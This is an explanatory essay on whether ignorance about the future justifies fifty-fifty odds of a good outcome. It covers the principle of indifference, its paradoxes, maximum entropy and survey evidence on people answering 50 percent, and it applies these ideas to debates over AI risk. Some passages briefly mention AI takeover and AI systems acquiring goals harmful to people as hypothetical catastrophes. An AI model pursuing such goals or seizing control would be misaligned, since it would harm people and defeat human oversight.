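# Whether deep uncertainty about the future pushes estimates of good outcomes toward one half

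## Three answers to the question of what ignorance implies

People often have to judge how likely a good outcome is while knowing very little about what will happen. How much their ignorance should affect that judgement is an old problem in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. In the last few years it has also become a public dispute, because people who disagree about the dangers of advanced AI tend to agree that it has no precedent.

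The economist Tyler Cowen made a strong claim of ignorance about advanced AI in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), an essay on Marginal Revolution, the economics blog he helps to run: "No one can foresee those futures!" People have drawn three different conclusions from that claim.

Cowen gave no number, but his recommendation suggests he thought the odds were good. He treated human extinction as one distant possibility among a great many, expected the benefits of AI to outweigh the harms considerably, and wanted society to go ahead.

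The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Astral Codex Ten) that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent, and that anyone who prefers another number needs to argue for it. He did not apply this rule to AI. He put the probability of extinction caused by AI at 33 percent, a figure he said came from thinking about the question a lot.

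The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt work on AI smarter than humans, concludes that the odds of a good outcome are poor. In *The Problem*, MIRI grants that nobody can predict the specifics of what such a system would do. It does not find this reassuring, because it thinks most of the goals the system might have would be very bad for people, much as most lottery tickets lose.

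### The vocabulary of the dispute

A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that it will rain thinks rain is more likely than not, but not certain. Two people can have different credences in the same event without either making an arithmetic error. But each person's credences must add up to 1 over a *partition*, which is a way of dividing all the possibilities into outcomes so that exactly one will occur. For a team in a football match, "win, draw, lose" is a partition, and so is "win, fail to win".

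A *base rate* is how often an outcome has occurred in a group of past cases, called the *reference class*. If 10 of 200 earlier launches of a rocket failed, the base rate of failure is 5 percent, which is a sensible starting credence that launch 201 will fail. But if the next launch is the first flight of a new design, the better reference class may be first flights, which might have failed half the time. A forecaster can't tell from the records alone which class to use, and has to argue for one.

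The term *deep uncertainty* comes from the literature on planning for things like climate change and large infrastructure, where ordinary forecasting tools fail. The DMDU (decision making under deep uncertainty) Society defines it as a condition in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, three things: the model that relates actions to consequences, the probability distributions for the model's inputs, and which consequences to consider and how much each matters. RAND, an American research institute, gives nearly the same definition on its page *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, but its last item covers only how to weigh and value the outcomes.

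For a forecaster, the main problem is that people don't know or agree on the right model, the possible outcomes or their probabilities. Disagreement about values matters too, because people who argue over the chance of a "good" outcome often haven't agreed on what would be good.

### Three kinds of ignorance

"Nobody knows how this will turn out" can be an admission of at least three different things.

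Ignorance may mean not knowing which outcome will occur while knowing the process that produces it. A gambler at a fair European roulette wheel is in this position. The wheel has 37 pockets, 18 of them red, so the chance of red is 18 in 37, or a little under 49 percent. The gambler can calculate the probability of winning any bet but cannot predict where the ball will land, even with more study of the rules.

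Deep uncertainty may mean that nobody knows whether the model is right. Before the Channel Tunnel opened in 1994, most forecasts of its passenger traffic left out competition from low-cost airlines and how ferry companies would change their prices. The forecasts were far too high, and twenty years after the opening, traffic had still not reached the predicted level. A wider margin of error calculated within one of those studies would have given little protection, because it would have covered only the variation possible under the study's assumptions, and those assumptions were wrong.

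This second kind is *model uncertainty*, and a careful forecaster reports it separately. The forum post *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* gives an example (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can). A forecaster's model gives disaster a probability of 0.99, but the forecaster lowers this to 0.90 to allow for the chance that the model is wrong in a way that makes disaster less likely. The forecaster can honestly report both numbers, 0.99 as the probability of disaster if the model holds and 0.90 as the probability all things considered.

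The speaker may instead mean that nobody can even list the outcomes. Cowen's example of the printing press is mostly of this sort. A well-informed person in Gutenberg's day would not have assigned any probability to the scientific revolution, because it would not have been on their list. Adding an entry called "something else" completes the list and lets the credences add up to 1. But nobody can tell from those words how likely the entry is, or whether people would welcome it if it came, and both gaps make it hard to estimate the chance of a good outcome.

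Cowen, Alexander and MIRI's staff describe different kinds of ignorance. Cowen is agnostic about both what the possible outcomes are and any model that might rank them. Alexander illustrated his rule with the question "are bloxors greeblic?" Because the words are made up, a reader has no model and knows only that the answer is yes or no. MIRI's staff admit to much less ignorance. They say they cannot tell which goals a superintelligent system would end up with, but they claim to know enough about the training process to say that current methods are very unlikely to produce the goals its developers intended.

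A critic of MIRI has to dispute its model, because saying that the future is unpredictable does not contradict MIRI's position. Its staff say the same about the specifics. A detailed model of disaster does not by itself answer Cowen, because his complaint is that people should not trust such models.

### Being unsure and being near one half

Having no idea what will happen does not always mean the odds are fifty-fifty, though in ordinary speech "I have no idea" and "it's fifty-fifty" are nearly interchangeable. Someone may have no idea how a coin will land or which ticket will win a lottery, but heads has a probability of one half and any given ticket has a much smaller one.

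Nobody knows how a fair coin will land, or which one of ten million lottery tickets will win. If anything, people are far more ignorant about the lottery. Information theory measures this ignorance as *entropy*. For equally likely outcomes, entropy is a close lower limit on the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the answer with the best possible questioning. The coin has an entropy of 1 bit, or one question, and the lottery has an entropy of log₂(10,000,000), or a little over 23 bits.

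In a fair lottery with ten million tickets, someone who holds one ticket should have a credence of one in ten million that it will win. The entropy of the question "will this ticket win?" is about 2.5 millionths of a bit, so the holder is almost certain of the answer, despite being very uncertain about which ticket will win. Uncertainty belongs to a question and a particular way of dividing up its answers, not to a situation as a whole. Someone who says that the future is radically uncertain has therefore not yet said how uncertain to be about extinction, prosperity or any other particular outcome.

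The lottery example supports neither pessimism nor optimism. If 9,999,999 of the ten million tickets carried a prize, every holder could be confident of winning something, even though nobody would know which ticket was the blank. A ticket holder's credence in winning comes from knowing the share of winning tickets and knowing that the draw is fair. For the long-run future, people dispute the equivalents of both.

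The coin teaches the converse lesson. A credence of one half is no sign of ignorance, since someone who has tested a coin for years and knows it to be fair will have exactly that credence about the next toss. Compare a second person, who draws a coin from a jar in which half the coins land heads 80 percent of the time and half land heads 20 percent of the time. Before the first toss this person's credence in heads is also one half:

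0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

Suppose both coins come up heads once. The tester's credence in another head stays at 0.5. For the person with the jar, the probability that the coin favours heads rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so the credence in another head becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After five heads in a row it is just under 0.80, while the tester, who trusts the years of testing, is still at 0.5. Both people started at 50 percent, but the tester had much more evidence for that estimate, and the figure alone doesn't show this difference.

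So a person can be deeply ignorant and have a credence near 0, or be well informed and have a credence of exactly one half. Whether deep ignorance should ever lead to a credence of one half is a separate question that needs its own argument.

### What counts as a good outcome

Two people asked for the chance that the future goes well might answer 85 percent and 5 percent without disagreeing. The first may be thinking of *survival*, meaning that humanity is still around. The second may be thinking of a *near-best future*, one that comes close to the best that people could have achieved. Most people probably have in mind something between the two, a *decent future*, in which humanity survives and life is on the whole worth living and not under the permanent control of a tyrant or a machine.

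Some philosophers separate these questions by definition. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defines "Surviving" as the probability of avoiding a future of near-zero value this century, and "Flourishing" as the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. A world in which some people were alive but a valueless AI had permanently taken over everything would count as a failure to survive in this sense.

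In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, the opening essay of the same series, William MacAskill gave rough figures that he described as close to his own views. He put the chance of survival this century above 80 percent, and the expected value of the future given survival below 10 percent of the best feasible. Whether these figures are optimistic depends on whether one cares about survival or about how good the future is given survival.

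The second figure is an average over many possible futures, so it is not a probability either. Very different spreads can give the same average. Every surviving future might be worth a little under a tenth of the best, in which case there is no chance of a near-best future, meaning one at least 90 percent as good as the best. Or nearly all of them might be worth nothing and a few might be close to the best. If no surviving future is worse than nothing, the chance of a near-best one must be below 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or about 11 percent, because a higher chance would by itself raise the average above a tenth. MacAskill's figure is therefore compatible with any chance from zero up to that limit.

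The same problem affects *P(doom)*, the informal name for the probability that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People use the term for different events. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* includes AI takeover as well as extinction, so an outcome in which humans survive but have no power would count as doom. Alexander's 33 percent is for extinction alone. MIRI's research leadership would put the probability of extinction at upward of 90 percent, conditional on there being no aggressive policy response in the near term.

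| Whose figure | The bad event | Condition or time limit | Probability of the bad event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | AI causes human extinction | None given | 33% |
| MIRI's research leadership | Human extinction | No aggressive near-term policy response | Upward of 90% |
| MacAskill | Humanity fails to survive, from any cause | This century | Below 20% |

One person could accept both of the first two rows. For example, someone could agree with MIRI that extinction is 90 percent likely without a strong policy response, think it 2 percent likely with one, and give governments a 65 percent chance of acting. Their overall estimate of extinction would be 0.35 × 0.90 + 0.65 × 0.02, or about 33 percent. Alexander did not claim to have reached his number this way. He and MIRI very likely do disagree about AI itself, but the gap between 33 and 90 percent does not show that they do.

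The three meanings of "good" also limit what ignorance could imply. On the definitions above, every near-best future is decent, and humanity survives in every decent future. A near-best future therefore cannot be more likely than a decent one, and a decent future cannot be more likely than survival. Anyone who gives even odds on a good outcome has to say which meaning they intend. If the odds are even for survival, for a decent future given survival, and for a near-best future given a decent one, then the probability is 50 percent for survival, 25 percent for a decent future, and 12.5 percent for a near-best one.

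## How indifference between outcomes gives one half, and how the division of outcomes changes it

The best-known argument from ignorance to a credence of one half uses the *principle of indifference*. According to this principle, someone with no reason to expect one outcome rather than another should give both the same credence. If exactly one of n such outcomes must happen, the equal credences must add up to 1, so each is 1/n. Either the future goes well or it does not, so each of these two outcomes gets a credence of 1/2.

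The idea is almost as old as probability theory. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in *Indifference*, mentions a 1678 memorandum in which Leibniz held that equally possible cases are equally probable, and thought that metaphysics could prove it. The economist John Maynard Keynes, whose 1921 treatise on probability forms part of *The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes* (1978), credited the rule to James Bernoulli and named it the principle of indifference. Laplace applied the same reasoning to astronomy, treating every direction from which a comet might approach the sun as equally likely. He calculated that very few comets should have hyperbolic orbits, and concluded that astronomers' failure to observe one needed no further explanation.

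Van Fraassen finds an ambiguity in these early uses. Someone who treats all directions as equally likely may mean only that they have no information about comets. Or they may be claiming that no physical cause favours any direction, which observations could disprove. A gambler who trusts a well-made die is making the physical claim. People who say that nobody can foresee the long-run future usually mean that they lack information, and it is much less clear that a lack of information can justify a particular probability.

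### Entropy and calibration

Two other arguments also lead to one half. One of them uses entropy, the measure of ignorance from information theory. If a statement has probability p, the entropy of the question "is it true?" is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy is about 0.47 bits when p is 0.9 and 0.88 bits when p is 0.7. It reaches its maximum, 1 bit, when p is 1/2. The rule of *maximum entropy* is to choose the most spread-out distribution that fits what one knows. Someone who knows nothing about the statement has no facts to fit, so they choose 1/2. Choosing any other number would imply they had information they don't have.

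The other argument is about calibration, which means that events someone gives a 30 percent probability happen about 30 percent of the time. If we start with any list of true-or-false statements and add the negation of each one, exactly half the entries on the longer list are true. Someone who cannot tell the entries apart has to give them all the same credence, and only 1/2 matches the share that are true.

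The calibration argument is sound, but it depends on how somebody made the list, as an example in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* shows. Someone sorts the outcomes of an unknown process into two bins and arbitrarily calls one of them "heads", without revealing which. If the label could equally well be on either bin, "heads" has a probability of one half, as it did for the coin drawn from the jar, whether the chances of the two bins are 90 and 10 percent or 99 and 1. The one half comes from the arbitrary labelling. The labels "good future" and "bad future" aren't arbitrary, because everyone knows which is which, so if good futures are in fact rare or common, nothing in the set-up cancels that out.

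### What total ignorance would require

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asks, "are bloxors greeblic?" The words carry no information, so a reader is almost totally ignorant of the answer. A reader who answers 50 percent must have no idea whether being greeblic is common, like having mass, or rare, like being made of gold.

Even then there are difficulties, some of which Alexander answered in a follow-up for subscribers. People argued about the follow-up in *Culture War Roundup for the week of January 15, 2024* (2024), a discussion thread on the forum The Motte, where one participant asked about a hundred bloxors instead of one. If each has a 50 percent chance of being greeblic, independently of the others, the chance that 70 or more are greeblic is about 0.004 percent. So a person who claims to know nothing about bloxors would be almost certain that fewer than 70 of the hundred are greeblic.

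Another participant replied that the bloxors need not be independent. The ignorant person can treat the proportion of greeblic bloxors as unknown and spread their credence evenly over every proportion from 0 to 1. Each bloxor still has a 50 percent chance of being greeblic, but every total from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so the chance of 70 or more is 31 in 101, or about 31 percent. This is a good reply to the charge of false certainty, but it also means that "50 percent for each bloxor" is consistent with two very different opinions about the whole group, and total ignorance gives no reason to prefer either.

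Compound statements cause more trouble. If "bloxors are greeblic" and "bloxors are grue" each have a probability of 1/2, the statement that both are true cannot also have a probability of 1/2 unless the two statements are always true or false together. According to the thread, Alexander answered that people should be neutral only about elementary statements and should work out the probabilities of compound ones from those. A critic there asked how someone who doesn't understand the words could know which statements are elementary. "Greeblic" might be short for "round and blue". I think the critic is right, because anyone who can recognise an elementary statement already knows something about what it means.

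Unlike the bloxors sentence, "the future goes well" has words people understand and a subject they know a good deal about. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander later wrote that someone with zero knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should say 50 percent. He said most people reject this number because they know that the world has lasted for eons, that most technologies don't destroy it, and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. In that essay, he put the chance that AI destroys all humans before 2100 at 20 percent.

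A good future is also a compound outcome, since a decent future requires survival and a near-best future requires both. Giving 1/2 to each of the three because we know nothing about them implies that survival guarantees a near-best future, which nobody who claims ignorance believes.

Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, used the same kind of test on people who told him that the chance of a total nuclear war in the next century must be 50/50 because it would be unprecedented. He would ask them for the chance of such a war in the next hundred years, in the hundred years after that, and in the two centuries together. Their rule gives 50 percent each time, which Wiblin calls a contradiction. The three answers are consistent only if a war in either century guarantees a war in the other, which is very hard to believe. If the two centuries were independent, the chance of a war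 in at least one of them would be 75 percent.

### Choosing the list of outcomes

The probability that indifference gives to a good future depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. Here, a future is "good" if humanity flourishes in it and bad otherwise.

| How someone divides the future | Share of each outcome | Probability of flourishing |
|---|---|---|
| Good; bad | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Extinction; survival without flourishing; flourishing | 1/3 | 1/3 |
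| Extinction; dystopia; middling; flourishing | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Extinction; dystopia; middling; flourishing on Earth only; flourishing in space too | 1/5 | 2/5 |

All four lists are proper partitions, and the same ignorant person could draw up any of them. Yet the probability of flourishing ranges from 1/4 to 1/2 across the lists, and it could be pushed arbitrarily close to 1 by adding more varieties of flourishing, or to 0 by adding more varieties of disaster.

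Someone who refuses to choose between the lists can end up with probabilities that add up to more than 1. Suppose they ask separately whether extinction, dystopia and flourishing will happen. Indifference between yes and no gives each outcome a probability of 1/2, for a total of 1.5, although at most one of the three can occur. They should then be willing to pay 50 cents for a bet on each outcome that pays $1 if it happens. They would spend $1.50 on the three bets and could never get back more than $1. The philosopher John Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, describes Keynes's version of this puzzle, in which the same reasoning gives a probability of 1/2 to each of red, black and blue as the color of a book cover that nobody has seen.

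Alexander himself relied on this weakness when he criticised Tyler Cowen, who had called extinction one distant possibility among many. In Astral Codex Ten he imagined an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders looking for uranium, or the ship might be empty. Someone might think of a hundred such stories, with only one ending in the aliens killing everybody. Alexander argued that this would not make the risk 1 percent, because the stories differ in how specific and how likely they are, and a more inventive person could lower the estimate just by thinking of more. The same objection applies when the list has only two entries, "good" and "bad", because each covers many different stories and nobody has shown that the two are equally likely.

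### Quantities that people can measure in several ways

One might hope to find a natural way to divide a short list of outcomes, but that hope is harder to sustain when the unknown is a quantity. Van Fraassen gives the example of a factory that makes iron cubes with edges up to 2 cm long. How likely is it that a given cube has an edge shorter than 1 cm?

Someone who spreads their credence evenly over the possible edge lengths, which go up to 2 cm, gives a probability of 1/2 that the edge is shorter than 1 cm. The same question, with the same information, gets a different answer if they spread their credence evenly over face areas or volumes instead. A cube with an edge shorter than 1 cm has a face area below 1 cm², out of a possible 4 cm², which gives 1/4. Its volume is below 1 cm³, out of a possible 8 cm³, which gives 1/8.

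In general, if someone is indifferent over the edge length raised to the power n, the answer is (1/2)ⁿ. This is close to 0 when n is large and close to 1 when n is close to 0, so the choice of scale can produce any probability in between.

The mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the most famous case in the nineteenth century. Draw a circle with an equilateral triangle inside it, its corners on the circle, and pick a chord at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? Norton sets out Bertrand's three answers:

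- Fix one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle and be indifferent over the angle at which it leaves. The chord is longer than a side only if it passes through the triangle, which takes up a third of the angles, so the answer is 1/3.
- Fix the chord's direction and be indifferent over how far it lies from the centre. It is longer than a side if that distance is under half the radius, so the answer is 1/2.
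- Be indifferent over where in the circle the chord's midpoint falls. The midpoint has to lie in an inner circle with half the radius, and so a quarter of the area, which makes the answer 1/4.

Bertrand's own verdict was that none of the answers is wrong, none is right, and the question is badly posed.

These cases all involve continuous quantities, but Norton shows that the problem can arise with only thirteen possibilities. He arranges 13 squares in a diamond, in rows of 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1. Somebody has picked one square, and nobody knows how. Indifference over the five rows gives each row 1/5, so the single squares at the top and bottom have 1/5 each. Both are in the middle column, so that column must have at least 2/5. But the columns also contain 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1 squares, and indifference over them gives the middle column only 1/5. No set of probabilities for the 13 squares satisfies both.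 A forecaster who sorts futures by who holds power, and then by how well people live, can run into the same conflict if some of the combinations are impossible.

The choice of scale doesn't always matter. Van Fraassen describes how Daniel Bernoulli argued in the 1730s that the planets could not have ended up in nearly the same plane by chance. Each of the six known planets had an orbit within 7.5 degrees of the sun's equator, out of a possible 90, so he put the chance for all six at (1/12)⁶, or about 3 in 10 million. Buffon measured the angles between the orbits instead, allowed for direction, and got (1/24)⁵, or about 1 in 10 million. The results differ by a factor of about three, which is too little to affect the argument.

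Two people who have no idea how long civilisation will last can reach very different probabilities of a good future, depending on the scale they use. Suppose it will last between one year and a billion years, and that lasting more than a million years counts as good. Someone who is indifferent over years gets a probability of 99.9 percent. Someone who is indifferent over tenfold ranges, so that lasting 10 to 100 years is as likely as lasting 100 to 1,000, gets 1/3, because three of the nine ranges lie above a million years.

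### Maximum entropy and the base measure

Maximum entropy looks like a way around this, since it replaces a judgement about outcomes with a calculation. But the calculation needs the same judgement as an input. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, the leading advocate of maximum entropy, dealt with the problem in 1968. Written out in full, the entropy of a set of probabilities is

H_m(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ)

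Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, and mᵢ is the weight outcome i has before we consider any evidence. These weights make up the *base measure*. The more familiar formula omits the weights because it sets them all to 1, which is already a choice to treat the listed outcomes alike. For a continuous quantity such as the edge length of a cube, an integral replaces the sum, and we have to choose whether to give equal weight to equal ranges of length or equal ranges of volume.

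If the weights are scaled to add up to 1, the entropy is at most zero, and it equals zero only when pᵢ equals mᵢ for every outcome. So with no evidence to take into account, maximising entropy just returns the base measure, which is the set of weights chosen at the start.

If the outcomes "good" and "bad" have equal weights, entropy is greatest when each has a probability of 1/2. But if someone gives equal weights to extinction, dystopia, middling and flourishing, and then groups the first three as "bad", the weights become 3/4 for bad and 1/4 for good. Relative to this base measure, entropy reaches its maximum of zero at a credence of 1/4 in a good future. A credence of 1/2 has an entropy of about −0.21 bits, so by this standard someone who says fifty-fifty is claiming to know something about the outcome.

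Maximum entropy is more useful to people who have some evidence, because they can use it to fit the evidence while departing as little as possible from the base measure. But the result still depends on the starting weights. Suppose evidence puts the probability of extinction at 10 percent, and there is no evidence about the relative probabilities of the other three outcomes. If all four outcomes began with equal weights, the remaining 90 percent splits evenly between the other three, and flourishing gets 30 percent. If flourishing began with a weight of 1/2 and the others with 1/6 each, flourishing gets 54 percent.

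A dispute over when advanced AI will arrive centered on this point. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote a report that gave a 10 percent chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, expected AI sooner. His reply, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), is a dialogue in which a fictional critic called Humbali keeps accusing him of overconfidence.

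Humbali argues that someone who expects AI soon puts more probability on each of the coming years than Open Philanthropy does, so their distribution has lower entropy. Humbali concludes that if they admit they might be wrong, they should move toward maximum entropy and so expect AI later.

Giving every calendar year an equal chance of being the year AI arrives requires a limit on the number of years. Without a limit, no distribution has the greatest entropy, because the probability can always be spread over more years. With a limit of 10,000 years, the distribution with the greatest entropy has its midpoint 5,000 years away and gives AI a 1 percent chance of arriving in the next century. Few people would call it humble to be 99 percent sure that AI is more than a century away. If equal ratios of time get equal weight instead, so that years 1 to 10 count as much as years 10 to 100, then starting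 one year from now and keeping the same limit gives a 50 percent chance of arrival within a century.

Humbali would not accept a date thousands of years away either. When pressed, he says that a distribution spread over the next century, with its midpoint in about 30 years, is realistically about as uncertain as anyone could be. That may be a sensible forecast, but it doesn't follow from maximum entropy over calendar years. Humbali has used his own opinion as the base measure and then criticised Yudkowsky for departing from it.

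### Attempts to restrict the principle

Keynes knew about the paradoxes and wanted to keep the principle for cases where it was safe. He required that the alternatives could not be split into further alternatives of the same kind. "Red or not red" fails because "not red" covers blue, black and many other colours, each an alternative of the same kind as red. The philosopher Frank Ramsey (1922), in *Mr Keynes on Probability*, doubted that Keynes had found conditions that worked. Keynes's example of a safe case was a point somewhere on a line divided into equal segments. Ramsey argued that if this case meets the conditions, an analogous one does too.

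Norton examines a similar repair, applying indifference only to the finest partition, the one with the most specific outcomes. This works for two coin tosses. Dividing the outcomes into no heads, one head and two heads suggests 1/3 each, but one head can come about in two ways, and the finer list of four cases gives the correct 1/4 each. Norton points out that the finer list is correct because the tosses are fair and independent, which is a physical fact. If all anyone knows is that two coins are lying in a display case, a collector may have put them there to show both sides, and then one head and one tail is the most likely arrangement. Colours have no finest partition, because one can always divide a range of wavelengths again.

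Futures, like colours and unlike coin tosses, have no fixed division into outcomes. "Humanity flourishes" can be divided by century, by form of government or by the number of planets settled, and each part can be divided again. A defender of indifference replies in *On Having No Clue*, a forum discussion, that splitting an alternative A into A1 and A2 adds information to the problem. That is a fair reply when A is only a label, but people who understand the words "a good future" already know that such a future could take many forms, so pointing this out gives them no new information.

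*Probability is Subjectively Objective* describes Jaynes's view that probabilities are in the mind, but that a given state of partial information allows only one correct starting distribution. To find it, he required the answer to stay the same under any change to the problem that makes no difference to what a person knows. Bertrand's question doesn't mention the circle's size or exact position, so Jaynes argued in 1973 that the answer shouldn't change if the circle were slightly larger or a little to one side. Only the distribution that gives 1/2 passes this test. That distribution also matches the results of throwing long straws from a distance at a circle on the floor.

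In a puzzle from van Fraassen, symmetry gives a good outcome a probability of exactly one half. Two islands lie in a river, one upstream of the other. A bridge joins each island to each bank, and a fifth bridge joins the islands. A storm has an independent 50 percent chance of destroying each bridge. A traveller wants to cross the river, and a boatman wants to sail down it through the gaps. Exactly one of them can succeed. Their problems have the same structure, with intact and broken bridges swapped, so they have the same chance of success, which must be 1/2.

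The argument needs every part of that symmetry. If each bridge had a 60 percent chance of surviving, the traveller's chance would be about 66 percent. To get one half for the future in the same way, one would need a way to swap good outcomes with bad ones that leaves everything people know unchanged. But people know, for instance, that humans are trying to bring about good outcomes and that many systems are easier to break than to build. Those facts may favour different sides, but swapping good and bad doesn't turn one fact into the other. Symmetry doesn't support Humbali's equal weights either, because reversing the order of calendar years would change what people know about AI.

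Jaynes's method also has trouble with the cube factory. If the unit of length makes no difference, the right distribution gives equal weight to equal ratios, so the range from 0.1 to 0.2 cm counts the same as the range from 1 to 2 cm. This removes the conflict between length, area and volume. But infinitely many such ranges fit between zero and 2 cm, so the weights add up to infinity unless the cubes have a minimum size. The method therefore gives a probability only if that minimum is known. The probability of an edge under 1 cm is about 70 percent if the minimum is 0.2 cm, and about 85 percent if it is 0.02 cm.

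The philosopher Michael Huemer proposed in 2009 that people should apply indifference to whichever variable is more basic in the order of explanation. Suppose a car travels 100 miles in somewhere between one and two hours, so that its average speed is between 50 and 100 miles an hour. Indifference over times gives a probability of 1/2 that the trip took less than an hour and a half, and indifference over speeds gives 2/3. Huemer's rule gives 2/3, because the car's speed explains how long the trip took and not the reverse. He used the same idea to defend learning from experience. He argued that the chance of an event explains how often it occurs, so people should be indifferent over chances, which is the assumption behind Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting the next case from past ones.

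Huemer's restriction is the most promising of these repairs because it gives a reason for preferring one scale to another. It rules out indifference between "good" and "bad" futures, since a future's goodness results from what happens and doesn't explain it. The basic variables might be how well institutions work, how hard it is to control new technologies, or which goals AI systems end up with. Choosing among these requires a theory of what shapes the future, and people facing deep uncertainty don't have a theory they agree on.

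Indifference about even the right variables need not give one half, because the probability of a good outcome also depends on how those variables combine. Suppose two basic factors determine how the future goes, whether people can control a dangerous technology and whether governments cooperate, and each has an independent probability of 1/2. A good outcome then has a probability of 1/4 if it requires both and 3/4 if either is enough.

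The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010 that the paradoxes are no reason to give up the principle of indifference. He used the cube factory to show this without any probabilities. Suppose the evidence supports "edge under 1 cm" and "edge over 1 cm" equally, and also equally supports a side area of 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4 cm². An edge under 1 cm means an area of 0 to 1 cm², and an edge over 1 cm means an area of 1 to 4 cm². So the evidence supports "1 to 2 cm²" exactly as well as "1 to 4 cm²". White thinks this is absurd, since the wider range includes the narrower one and much more. Because the argument reaches this result without turning equal support into equal probability, he thinks one of the judgements of equal support must be wrong. Norton instead accepts the odd result and concludes that total ignorance isn't a probability.

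If White is right, the principle survives but is much less useful to someone who wants to get from ignorance to one half. Under the principle, they should give a good future a credence of 1/2 if their evidence supports a good and a bad future equally. They still have to show that it does, and being unable to rule out either one isn't enough. Humbali makes this mistake in Yudkowsky's dialogue by calling two speculations about the brain equally plausible because nobody can know that either is false. One is that the slow strengthening of connections between neurons adds a lot to the brain's computing. The other is that the brain is already nearly as efficient as any thinking machine could be, so a computer would have to simulate every molecule of its chemical signals. Yudkowsky's character can't disprove either, but he finds the first much easier to believe because surprises of that sort have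 happened before.

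## Experiments on people who answer fifty-fifty when they do not know

The principle of indifference is a rule about what people should believe when they don't know. Psychologists have studied what people actually say when asked for a probability they don't have. Many say "fifty-fifty", and some of them don't mean that the probability is 50%.

By the late 1990s, several surveys had asked people to estimate the chance of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer or smoking, and more people had answered 50% than seemed reasonable. *Fifty-fifty=50%?* (Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin, 1999) examined this "blip" at 50.

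In two studies, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin traced the blip at 50 to open-ended questions, where respondents supply a number. The blip disappeared when a scale with explicit options replaced the open question. Someone who believed the risk was 50 percent would have had no reason to answer differently on the new scale. The researchers concluded that some respondents had used 50 to mean "fifty-fifty" in the everyday sense of "I have no idea."

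These answers can badly distort a survey's average. Suppose 100 people estimate the chance of a rare disaster. Eighty-five think it is 2 percent, and the other fifteen write 50 because they have no idea. The average is 9.2 percent, mostly because of those fifteen answers, although nobody believes the chance is close to that. The median, or middle answer, is still 2 percent.

Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, warned decision analysts about this problem and looked at how to redistribute the excess 50s. Redistributing them may describe the group more accurately, but it can't recover an individual's estimate if the person never had one. Economists face the same difficulty when they use survey answers to model how people make decisions. *What can we learn from the fifties?* reports that answers cluster at 50 in several surveys that ask for probabilities,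 and some of those 50s probably carry no information.

Researchers can also ask people what they meant by their answers. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 respondents to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and to say whether each number was a good estimate or whether they did not know the chances. A surveyor can use the extra question to distinguish someone who writes 50 after thinking about their health from someone who writes 50 with no idea of their chances.

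Scott Alexander meant his 50 percent for the bloxors as a probability and was prepared to calculate with it. But a survey respondent who gives a 50 percent chance that the future will go well may have no belief about how often such futures turn out well, and may not be willing to bet at even odds. Counting that person as halfway between the optimists and the pessimists would be a mistake.

### Answers that depend on the number of options

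People who mean their answer as a number are also drawn toward giving each outcome an equal probability, and that probability depends on how the question is worded. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, give the example of asking how likely Sunday is to be hotter than every other day next week, or how likely the hottest day of the week is to be Sunday. Both questions are about the same event, but the first makes it easy to think of two outcomes, Sunday being hottest or not, while the second brings to mind all seven days.

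Fox and Rottenstreich found that people's judgments lean toward what they call an *ignorance prior*, which gives equal probability to each outcome the person has in mind. The ignorance prior is 1/2 for the first question and 1/7 for the second. Psychologists call this effect *partition dependence* because the answer depends on how the person divides up the possibilities.

The same thing happens when a professional draws up the list. Decision analysts often give an expert a set of events that covers every possibility and ask for the probability of each. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, showed that experts assign probabilities that are too close to equal, whichever events the analyst lists. They suggested that a typical assessor starts by giving every listed event the same probability, then adjusts too little for what they know.

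A simple way to model this is as a weighted average of the evidence and the ignorance prior:

p = w × e + (1 − w) × 1/n

Here p is the probability the person reports, e is the probability their evidence supports, n is the number of outcomes they have in mind, and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight they put on the evidence.

Suppose someone has seen a forecast of a warm weekend that supports a 30 percent chance that Sunday will be the hottest day of the week. They aren't confident about reading forecasts, so w, the weight they put on this evidence, is 0.6. If they are thinking of two outcomes, they report 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 1/2, or 38 percent. If they are thinking of seven, they report 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 1/7, or about 24 percent. Wording the question to suggest seven outcomes instead of two therefore lowers the answer by 14 percentage points and turns an overestimate into an underestimate.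 If w were 0.9, the gap would be less than 4 points.

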